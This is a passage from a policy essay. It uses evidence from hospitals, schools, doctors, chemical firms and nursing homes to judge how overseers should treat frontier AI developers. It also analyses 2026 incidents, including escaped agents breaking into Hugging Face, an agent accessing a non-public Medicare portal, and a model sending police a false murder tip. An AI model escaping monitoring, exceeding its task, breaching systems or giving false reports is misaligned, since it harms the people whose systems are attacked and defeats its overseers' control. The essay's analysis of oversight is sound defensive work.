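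Wales also had targets, but treated them more as hopes than as requirements. Its government let some trusts miss them without telling the patients on their waiting lists, and in 2003–04 it set trusts 104 targets. Managers believed that missing a target would bring them extra money. They had some reason to, because in 2004 the government began paying for operations elsewhere for patients who had waited too long, at no cost to the hospital that had kept them waiting.

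Bevan (2010), in *Performance measurement of "knights" and "knaves"*, describes the reasoning that if everyone in a hospital is already doing their best, a missed target must mean they need more resources. Scotland's government made a similar assumption about motives and didn't hold hospitals to account for their measured performance or publish each hospital's waiting times.

### Waits fell much further in England

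Researchers compared the countries using difference-in-differences. Suppose long waits fell by 50 patients per hospital in England and by 10 in Wales over the same years. Whatever affected both countries probably explains 10 of the 50, so researchers attribute the other 40 to the English regime. This works only if long waits would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. That is plausible here because the hospitals had a common history and health spending per person rose at similar rates.

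Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, used quarterly figures for every hospital trust in England and Wales from June 1999 to March 2006. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland between 1997 and 2004. They followed this with *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), which looked at the whole range of waiting times and at what else might have suffered. They estimated these effects of the English regime:

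| Compared with | Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | Patients at a typical trust waiting beyond the 18-, 15- and 12-month limits | Fell to zero |
| Wales | Patients at a typical trust waiting 9 to 12 months | Fell by 67% |
| Scotland | Share of the list waiting more than 6 months | Fell by about 20% |
| Scotland | Share waiting more than 9 months | Fell by about 35% |
| Scotland | Share waiting more than 12 months | Fell by about 60% |
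| Scotland | Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Scotland | Wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded | 55 days shorter |

Scotland's published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but they left out patients who had postponed an operation, whose cases had low priority, or who fell into certain other categories. In December 2002 the official count included fewer than 79,000 of the nearly 109,000 people waiting. Propper and colleagues found that Scotland would have missed its target if the missing patients had been counted. Some hospitals may have used these categories to move people off the list, though the data can't show whether they did. Either way, the Scottish government didn't check up on its hospitals and didn't have a very good idea of how they were doing.

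These comparisons don't isolate the effect of trust. The English regime combined tighter targets, published results and the threat of dismissal, and Propper and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions. Wales combined trust with vague goals and a subsidy for failure. A government that trusted its managers but gave them one clear goal and no reward for missing it might have done better.

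Evidence from ambulance services suggests that a clear target isn't enough. From 1996, English services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but before the star ratings some managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted towards their stars, in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) found in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, which had the same target but no star ratings, missed it by wide margins.

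### Information alone did little

Scotland trusted hospitals to improve once they could see how their clinical results compared with their peers'. From 1984 an audit group published reports with figures such as death rates after strokes and heart attacks, and stressed that they weren't a league table. Hospital staff rarely used the reports. They had some excuse, because the data were poor and the reports were hard to interpret.

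A Wisconsin study by Judith Hibbard and colleagues, which used better data, compared hospitals whose safety scores were made public, hospitals whose managers received their scores privately, and hospitals that received no report. As Bevan and Hamblin recount, the publicly ranked hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Patients didn't switch hospitals, and managers hadn't expected them to. The managers of hospitals with poor scores acted because they worried about their reputations.

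That managers care what people think of them fits Pettit's view. But he expected people to behave well when others showed a good opinion of them in advance, whereas the star ratings worked mostly through the threat of a bad one. In his full proposal, an overseer openly trusts an organisation and everyone can later see whether it deserved that trust. Neither country tested this, because Wales used little publicity and England showed little trust.

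### Cheating on the targets

Some of the improvement in England was fake. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s measured is what matters*, collected evidence of gaming from official inquiries, surveys and spot checks:

- In a third of ambulance services, there was evidence that somebody had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.
- Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit.
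- Hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- Nine trusts improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

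Patient surveys also differed from the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed remembered being dealt with that quickly. Patients' memories may be unreliable, but the gap is large.

Nobody systematically audited the figures, even though many came from the trusts the government was judging. Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. A chief executive who honestly reported a bad result had a good chance of losing her job, while one who misreported it was unlikely to be caught. Bevan and Hood suggest that the government may not have wanted to check too closely, because the improvements were evidence of its own success.

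Bevan and Hood also worry that gaming spreads, because honest managers see that their honesty puts them at a disadvantage and some of them start to cheat. The evidence can't show how many did. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target, but each study looked at a different target and different organisations.

The gains were still mostly real. Propper and colleagues found that English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment than they would have without the targets. They found no fall in emergency admissions or in quality of care, as far as death rates can measure it. Some hospitals did suspend or remove patients from their waiting lists, apparently without harming the patients' health.

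Besley and colleagues found that hospitals at first met the limits partly by making other patients wait longer. This added up to a month to the average wait in the first two years, but the effect had gone by the fourth year. Propper's team found no sign that urgent patients waited longer, so hospitals probably delayed people with routine problems.

England's mistake was to threaten hospital managers without checking the numbers they reported. Better auditing would have sacrificed far less than abandoning the targets, and it might have saved some people's sight.

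### Wales abolishes its school league tables

Schools are a useful comparison because this time Wales removed some existing pressure. In 1992 the British government began publishing tables of exam results for secondary schools in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into rankings. The Welsh government stopped publishing the tables in July 2001 because teachers disliked them and it wanted an alternative to England's market-oriented approach to public services. Inspections continued, and students still took the same exams, GCSEs, at the end of compulsory schooling.

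In *A natural experiment in school accountability* (2010), Burgess, Wilson and Worth compared Welsh results before and after the change with those in England. They estimate that abolishing the tables lowered each Welsh student's results by a total of 1.92 GCSE grades, about the difference between a B and a D in one subject. The share of students with at least five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points per school. On optimistic estimates of the benefits of smaller classes, a school would have to cut class sizes by about 30 per cent to make up the loss.

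The researchers found a similar effect on a measure that the English tables didn't include, which suggests that students in Wales really had learned less and that English schools hadn't done better simply by gaming the tables.

Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect, presumably because their staff cared about results anyway or had little to fear from a ranking. The damage was in the other three-quarters, and the University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'* reports that the schools with the poorest and lowest-attaining students fell behind the most. Under any regime based on trust, the organisations that least need supervision will make trust look like a success.

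The Welsh minister had said that schools would go on publishing their own results. Burgess and colleagues checked 17 secondary schools in Cardiff and found that 12 had published their latest headline figure on their websites or in annual reports. The other five had significantly worse results than the local average. In the English city of Plymouth, the six schools that published their figure were all above average. Because the weaker schools did not publish, the available results gave a flattering picture without anyone having to lie.

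Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *Does ‘naming and shaming’ work for schools and hospitals?*, call the Welsh approach "trust and altruism" and conclude that it produced worse results on each government's main goals. According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, Wales reversed its policy on league tables in 2011, partly because of the research.

A head teacher with many worries may pay more attention to the one that appears in the newspaper, so it would be wrong to conclude that Welsh teachers and managers were knaves. Scholz gave much the same explanation for the effect of small safety fines on American plants.

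### Doctors judging doctors

British doctors had much more independence than schools or hospitals. Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858 to keep a register of qualified doctors, and for most of its history doctors dominated it. The GMC could strike a doctor off for serious misconduct, but otherwise a registered doctor could normally practise until retirement without having to show he was still competent. The justification was that only doctors could judge medical work, and that they would want to protect their profession's good name.

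Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, mostly by injecting them with opiates. In 1976 a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction to pethidine, an opioid painkiller. The General Medical Council sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. In March 1998 a doctor at a neighbouring practice told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police looked into it, found nothing and closed the case. Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September.

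The government set up an inquiry under a judge, Dame Janet Smith. Its fifth report, published in December 2004, examined how the GMC had handled complaints about doctors over 23 years, according to the Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005). Smith found that the GMC's culture had focused "too much on being fair to doctors" and not enough on protecting patients. The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog* also quotes her complaint that doctors were still unwilling to report one another.

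Dame Janet Smith, who chaired the Shipman Inquiry, told reporters that many doctors thought the General Medical Council (GMC) was supposed to represent them, when its job was to regulate them (The Independent). But she did not say in her report that the GMC had let Shipman get away with murder. The GMC replied that it had accepted from the start that its old procedures were inadequate, and that it had just introduced new ones (Public Finance's *Physicians regulatory body, heal thyself*).

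Another failure was that the local health bodies that dealt with family doctors had no monitoring that might have picked up irregular conduct, according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a charity. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later calculated that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised the alarm about Shipman by the mid-1980s. An alarm would have given someone a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't have proved wrongdoing, since a doctor with many elderly patients will also sign many death certificates.

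Shipman wanted to do harm, which puts him outside the three kinds of developer. Other medical scandals of the time were more ordinary. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, far too many children died after heart surgery. Bevan and Hood describe its staff as "honest triers", who didn't advertise their failures but didn't hide the figures either. They contrast Bristol with St George's in London, which drew attention to bad runs in its own heart and lung transplants and stopped doing them before the government intervened. The failures had different causes:

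| Who | What went wrong | Motive or competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipman | He murdered patients | Motive, in the form of malice |
| The GMC | It put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients, and its procedures were inadequate | Some of both: loyalty to the profession and poor organisation |
| Local health bodies | They had no monitoring that might have detected irregular conduct | Competence |
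| Bristol | Surgeons kept operating on children despite high death rates | Competence |
| St George's | Too many transplant patients died, but the hospital reported this and stopped | Competence, limited by good motives |

The staff at both Bristol and St George's meant well. St George's limited the damage because it recognised that its results were bad and acted on them. Bristol lacked that ability, so its staff's good intentions did little to help the children there.

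### Checking doctors every five years

The GMC had already been planning regular checks on doctors when Smith's report came out. The government postponed them to take account of her criticisms, and they finally began in December 2012 under the name of revalidation. The process works like this:

1. Each doctor collects evidence about their work, including feedback from patients and colleagues.
2. They discuss it with an appraiser, usually another doctor, once a year.
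3. A senior doctor called a responsible officer, normally at the organisation they work for, considers the results along with any other concerns.
4. About every five years, the responsible officer recommends that the GMC renew the doctor's licence, or postpones the recommendation, or reports that the doctor isn't taking part.

Doctors still judge doctors under this system, but now they have to do it regularly. A doctor who doesn't pass can lose the licence to practise.

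*Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018) examined revalidation's effects on hospital patients, using records of six common conditions and procedures, such as heart attacks and hip replacements, from 2008 to 2015. Consultants (senior hospital doctors) went through revalidation at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from the general improvement in care. They found no effect on the quality of care, even among consultants whose results had previously been poor.

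Perhaps the effect was too small to detect. In nearly all the outcomes studied, no more than 11 per cent of the variation came from differences between doctors or between hospitals. The rest came from chance and differences between patients that the data didn't capture. A consultant also usually treats too few patients with a given condition for anyone to estimate their performance reliably. Revalidation might have improved things that the records don't measure, and the responsible officers reported many improvements in how their organisations supervised doctors.

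The clearest measurable effect of revalidation was that more consultants stopped practising. At any given time, those waiting for their first recommendation were 2.33 times as likely to stop as they had been before revalidation applied to them. Patients of the doctors who left didn't have significantly higher death rates than patients of those who stayed, so this measure doesn't show that revalidation drove out the worst doctors. Some good doctors may have retired early to avoid the paperwork.

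In UMbRELLA's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), a study for the GMC by a group of universities and health bodies, appraisers reported that they had formally passed on concerns about 1.7 per cent of the 30,536 doctors they had appraised in a year. They had noticed problems with another 5.2 per cent and mostly dealt with them in the appraisal itself. Many of these problems were about stress, health or trouble at work, which doctors may be more willing to discuss with a sympathetic colleague. One appraiser admitted not warning doctors about the duty to report concerns, because the warning made them less open.

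Few doctors expected appraisal to catch a determined wrongdoer. One psychiatrist said Shipman "would have ticked all the boxes and sailed through". Archer and colleagues examined about 100 cases of concern about family doctors. Most began with a patient's complaint, and hardly any with an appraisal. Investigators quite often found other problems that nobody had complained about. This suggests a lot of poor practice goes unnoticed until somebody outside the profession objects.

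Revalidation also worked less well for temporary staff and doctors in private practice, who often had no single organisation responsible for them. Archer and colleagues warn that stricter supervision in hospitals could push some doctors into temporary or private work. The researchers couldn't show that revalidation was worth its cost.

Revalidation, which Shipman's crimes helped to bring about, probably wouldn't have stopped him. It suits doctors who have fallen behind but are willing to learn, and is much weaker against those who choose what evidence to show. It also doesn't seem to have improved outcomes for patients of weak consultants, at least in its first few years.

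### The chemical industry promises to behave

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide, leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared that the public and governments would turn against them. Canada's chemical industry began a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. To remain members, companies had to promise to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. At first companies assessed their own progress, without outside auditors, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

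Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that American law had required from factories since the late 1980s. They adjusted for how toxic the chemicals were and the size of each plant. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some companies will join for the reputation without doing what the programme requires.

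This doesn't prove that the programme slowed anyone down, because the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to deal with this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would take part. Using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants, they estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. Membership may have given companies some protection from criticism, which made further cuts seem less urgent.

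The same two researchers found almost the opposite for accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care had cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about 69 per cent, even though it had no outside checks. An explosion can kill a company's own workers, wreck its equipment and embarrass the entire industry, so companies have good reasons to help each other prevent one. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, who may never find out what made them ill. Self-regulation seems to work best when companies would suffer the harm themselves.

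In the early 2000s the American association made outside certification compulsory for members and started publishing more information about their performance. There is little evidence on whether this helped. The studies of pollution and accidents by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 2001, so they cover the programme only when companies still assessed themselves. The two changes also came at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The certificate mainly shows that a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution, which doesn't necessarily mean it pollutes less.

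The compulsory reports that made these studies possible may have achieved more than the club did. Besley and colleagues cite research finding that releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45 per cent in the first eight years of reporting, apparently because the public could see who the worst polluters were. A later review judged the reporting scheme ineffective, but it relied on older evidence, so the scheme's effect isn't settled.

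### What carries over to frontier AI

AI overseers can't copy the star ratings directly, because catastrophes are harder to count than waiting times. Suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 4 per cent chance. After five years there is still a 78 per cent chance that neither has caused one, in which case their records will look equally good. Archer and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with consultants, because consultants treat patients every week.

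An overseer would have to measure something else, such as how quickly a developer stops a model in an unannounced drill, what share of its training runs it monitors, or how many incidents outsiders find before the company reports them. Each of these measures can improve without making anyone safer, as happened when hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances to meet a target. A developer might rehearse only the kind of shutdown it expects her to test. She should therefore change the measures from time to time, check the raw data herself, and look at some things that have no target.

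There are also only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than a hundred hospital trusts in England. This makes it hard to learn whether a regime works, because one unusual developer could distort any comparison. The biggest developers also sell their models worldwide, so there may be no group outside the regime to compare them with, as Wales was for England. But having so few developers makes them easier to check. England would have needed a large staff to audit every hospital's figures, while an AI overseer could examine every developer thoroughly each year.

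The managers who responded to star ratings worked for a government that could remove them. The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies are public, easy to understand and likely to be published again, so they have most of the features that Hibbard thought a ranking needs. But the institute can't remove a chief executive whose company gets an F, and customers may not care. Embarrassment alone was enough in Wisconsin, though hospital managers live among their patients and probably feel it more than AI executives would. If an AI law relies on published ratings, it should probably attach a penalty that executives would mind, such as losing the right to hold a job that involves approving releases.

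The Welsh hospitals also show a risk in helping companies that struggle. An overseer can sensibly lend security engineers to a weak developer, unless the developer learns that neglecting security gets it free engineers. To prevent this, the overseer could charge the developer for the engineers and hold back its next release until the work is finished.

Voluntary publication is a poor substitute for a legal duty to publish. The four AI companies that didn't answer the institute's survey also got the four lowest grades. This resembles what happened with the schools in Cardiff, although not answering may itself have lowered the companies' grades. Since patients' complaints revealed more than doctors' appraisals did, an AI overseer should make it easy for outsiders to complain, especially companies whose systems an AI agent has entered.

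The accident figures from Responsible Care are the strongest evidence here for trusting AI developers. Developers would suffer if thieves stole their model weights or if one of their agents caused a scandal, so they have reason to cooperate on preventing both. But chemical companies weren't racing to build a plant that would put their rivals out of business. When a precaution would make a developer lose its lead and the harm from skipping it would fall on strangers, the pollution figures are probably a better guide to how the developer will behave.

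## Can an overseer tell the three kinds apart?

Under Responsible Care, the same chemical companies seem to have become safer but polluted more, so labelling them trustworthy or untrustworthy would have been wrong about either their safety or their pollution. An overseer who wants to tailor oversight to the developer still has to judge whether it is well-meaning, self-interested or careless, if only for each particular failure. A government that follows Hume doesn't need to make that judgment, because it treats every developer as self-interested. Combined safeguards don't depend much on it either. The case for tailoring therefore depends largely on how often officials would judge correctly.

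Baldwin and Black think tailoring enforcement to firms' reasons for breaking a rule is more efficient than starting gently with everyone, at least where those reasons are cheap to investigate. For example, starting with advice, at the bottom of an enforcement pyramid, wastes time if officials know that most offenders ignore it. With frontier AI, investigating those reasons is expensive, and a wrong diagnosis can do harm that outweighs the expense.

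The invented losses that earlier compared trust, deterrence, assistance and combined safeguards can also show how accurate an overseer has to be:

| Developer | Right response | Loss if she is right | Average loss if she is wrong | Loss with combined safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | Trust | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Self-interested | Deterrence | 20 | 90 | 25 |
| Careless | Assistance | 15 | 55 | 20 |
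| Average | | 11.7 | 51.7 | 21.7 |

If the three kinds are equally common and the overseer identifies a developer's kind correctly with probability *q*, tailoring loses 11.7*q* + 51.7(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the combination's loss of 21.7 only when *q* is above 0.75. If self-interested developers do ten times as much harm, *q* has to be above 0.9.

Misplaced trust costs far more than misplaced suspicion in this example, though needless suspicion can also change how people behave afterwards.

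### Mixed motives in nursing homes

In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite reported how inspectors' attitudes affected compliance in Australian nursing homes around 1990. Compliance fell in homes whose inspectors stigmatised them for breaking rules, and rose by about as much where inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated the staff with respect. In homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors, the change in compliance was between these two. Respectful disapproval made no difference where the home and its inspectors had no existing tie.

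Other work from the same project questioned whether there are distinct kinds of offender to diagnose. Valerie Braithwaite, John Braithwaite, Diane Gibson and Toni Makkai wrote the study that Baldwin and Black cite against Kagan and Scholz's typology, "Regulatory Styles, Motivational Postures and Nursing Home Compliance" (1994). A motivational posture is the stance someone takes towards a regulator. Three of the four researchers later wrote a book, *Regulating Aged Care*, which lists five postures:

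- commitment, or believing in what the regulator is trying to do
- capitulation, or accepting its authority without much enthusiasm
- resistance, or objecting to how it uses its power
- disengagement, or no longer caring what it thinks
- game-playing, or looking for ways round the rules

A manager can hold several of these at once, and may move from one to another depending on how inspectors treat her. An inspector's judgment that she is a game-player may therefore become wrong within days, partly because of what the inspector did in the meantime.

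The project's studies of deterrence also had mixed results. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives. They found some evidence that homes complied better if the executive thought inspectors were likely to detect violations, but none that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered. So these executives didn't weigh penalties as a pure calculator would.

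According to an article published by IIRP, a graduate school for restorative practices, Ann Jenkins found in the same project's data that people's confidence in their own ability was important for compliance. This suggests one way the kinds can become hard to tell apart. A manager who keeps failing inspections may stop believing she can pass and give up trying, which makes her incompetence look like defiance.

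A frontier developer is probably even harder to classify than a nursing home, where one person's attitude can matter a lot. Two incidents in 2026 show how far public evidence can establish whether even a single decision was well-meaning, self-interested or careless.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. The next sign of trouble came on 4 July, when agents caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know what the team had seen in May. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and then resumed its evaluations of its models' hacking ability. By 8 July agents were online again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging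 Face.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate. The company connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

On the well-meaning reading, OpenAI ran a test that any careful developer should run, and owned up a day after it understood what had gone wrong. It had reduced the models' safeguards to find out the most they could do. It then published a 37-page report, let outside researchers study the agents' transcripts, and delayed its largest training run. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. A purely self-interested company might also have confessed, because it would have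 looked much worse if Hugging Face had traced the attack to it first.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, leans towards the self-interested reading. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, and his lawyers argue in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. They blame a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. They also say that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports the state's claim that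 OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents.

These are one side's allegations, but OpenAI's own account supports part of the argument. The company monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Someone had decided what to monitor, and monitoring more would have cost money.

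OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Its spokesman said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim about other labs has some support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that the evaluation group METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Four advocacy groups have also sued five developers together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other things, reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the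 Philadelphia police.

This is a fair defence against the charge that OpenAI is unusually bad, but a poor one against the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because the attack was easier to foresee if many labs had already seen their agents misbehave. A shared failing also needn't be innocent, since companies in a race may all skip the same precaution for the same reason.

Carelessness best explains the missed warnings. One team saw the problem in May, different people handled the outage in July, and OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. The call on 17 July is hard to explain otherwise, because whoever contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer almost certainly didn't know that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

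California's lawyers write that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. Ignoring a warning is different from missing it, but the state can get much of what it wants without proving which happened. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. California's unfair-competition law generally allows such orders without proof of intent.

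The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control, which an overseer would badly want to know. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned from Hugging Face. In its published account, OpenAI credits its own alert on 19 July. If OpenAI found the problem itself, it deserves some credit for reporting it. Internal messages from those few days should settle which account is correct.

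### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

The second case was less destructive but is harder to diagnose. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month and complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He said the agent wasn't believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

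In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timing, which divides the delay into three parts. Each has a plausible explanation under all three assumptions, though some of these explanations are guesses:

| Delay | If OpenAI was well-meaning | If it was self-interested | If it was careless |
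|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 54 days before its security team recorded the breach, by 12 August | It found the breach only because it chose to search billions of old runs | It had saved money by not watching those runs at the time | Nobody noticed that an agent had gone beyond its task |
| At least 29 more days before it told Australia | Staff were checking the facts and had other cases to deal with | It was already in trouble over Hugging Face and wanted no second scandal | Nobody was in charge of telling governments |
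| Nine more days before the prime minister's office knew | It wrote to the agency's address for security tips and offered a briefing | It presented its own break-in as a "security vulnerability" and hoped for little attention | Nobody thought to phone a senior official |

The first delay is mostly evidence about OpenAI's monitoring, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI also deserves some credit for the search, which uncovered a breach that Australia might never have found.

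Australia was responsible for part of the third delay. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am, and the agency's cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, after a weekend. This looks like slow procedure, since the agency had no obvious reason to hide anything, and a company's delays may not be a sign of guilt either.

The 29 days between recording the Medicare breach and telling Australia are the hardest part of the delay to excuse. OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, about halfway through that period, so it was evidently able to write up an incident. But the same people may have been working on both, and they may have given the Medicare breach lower priority because they had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI held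 the news back or put the other incident first. To find out, an investigator would have to read what staff wrote to each other between 12 August and 10 September, and check whether anyone asked to tell Australia sooner and what answer they got.

### Evidence that separates the kinds

A fact helps with diagnosis only if one kind of developer is more likely to produce it than another. Suppose an overseer starts out thinking that the three kinds are equally likely, and that after an incident they would report it with these probabilities:

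| | Well-meaning | Self-interested | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before any outsider knows | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Reports after the victim has gone public | 95% | 80% | 70% |

If the developer reports before any outsider knows, the chance that it is well-meaning rises from 33 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.3), or 69 per cent. If it reports after the victim has gone public, the chance rises only to 39 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why OpenAI's report to Australia, though late, may be better evidence of good faith than its prompt admission about Hugging Face. Nobody in Canberra seems to have been close to discovering the Medicare breach.

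Commitments that require a sacrifice help for a similar reason. A developer that quarantines a model and delays its biggest training run gives up something a self-interested company would rather keep. The overseer should also ask what else the company faced at the time. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its testing before release. Recruiting them presumably took longer than a day, so the lawsuit itself can't have been the whole reason. But the investigation behind it had already been going on for some time, and a company under investigation has a selfish reason to look responsible.

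A company that fails again after a warning can't claim it didn't know about the problem, but it may be unable to fix it rather than unwilling. To judge which, the overseer can look at what the company did after the warning, such as whether it assigned people and money to the repair. She can also compare how quickly it reports good and bad news. A disorganized company will probably be late with both. If it announces a benchmark record within hours but takes a month to report a breach, disorganization is a less likely explanation.

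Internal documents are the most direct evidence of motive, because they may show whether anyone weighed a precaution's cost and decided against it. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records about the Hugging Face attack (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). But hindsight makes documents look worse than they are, and in a company with thousands of people, somebody will have warned about almost anything. What the team noticed about the agents in May, for example, would look damning to an investigator who didn't know that the information never reached the leaders responsible.

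Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as whether the safety team had asked for monitoring on those evaluations and who refused. General warnings are less useful. California's lawyers quote current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". These quotes show that some staff were worried, and perhaps that they felt free to say so, but not why a particular monitor was off. Former staff may have grievances and current staff may own shares, so the overseer should ask several people about the same decision.

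### Trading access for trust

All of this evidence comes after something has gone wrong. An overseer might learn more in advance by making an offer that different kinds of developer would answer differently. The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in 1973, using education as his example. Education can show that a job applicant is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get.

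Here the signal is full access. The overseer promises to treat a developer as trustworthy, with quicker reviews and fewer inspections, if it lets her staff see any log and talk to any employee. Being treated that way is worth 10 to every developer, but access costs them different amounts:

| Developer | Benefit | Cost of full access | Net gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 10 | 4 | 6 |
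| Careless | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Concealing | 10 | 15 | −5 |

For the well-meaning developer, the only burden of an inspection is the disruption. The burden is greater for the careless developer because it first has to find its own records. The concealing developer would also face the consequences of whatever the inspectors found, so it alone refuses. In general, the offer exposes concealment when the benefit is more than 6 and less than 15. It doesn't detect self-interest as such, since a selfish company with nothing to hide would accept. That hardly matters, because the overseer isn't looking for selfish companies that follow the rules.

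The overseer can tell the three kinds apart only if the benefit of being trusted is neither too small nor too large. If it were worth only 5, the careless developer would refuse too, and the overseer couldn't tell it from the concealing one. If it were worth 20, all three would accept. That is a danger when companies are racing, because a quicker review might let one launch before its rivals. The overseer should therefore keep the reward modest, even though a bigger one would attract more volunteers.

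Accepting the offer still doesn't show that a developer is competent. A careless developer accepts in good conscience and may have no idea what the inspectors will find. The overseer needs a test of skill, such as unannounced drills, to tell it from a well-meaning one. Suppose a well-run developer passes 95 per cent of drills and a badly run one passes 60 per cent. The first has a 77 per cent chance of passing five in a row, and the second an 8 per cent chance. A single drill would be much less informative, because the badly run developer would pass more often than not. Drills don't reveal motive, however, because a company that hides its incidents may still be excellent at stopping models.

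The overseer shouldn't trust a developer until it has both accepted and passed scrutiny. Otherwise, a careless developer would get lighter supervision for being open, even though it needs close supervision.

### When access stops being a signal

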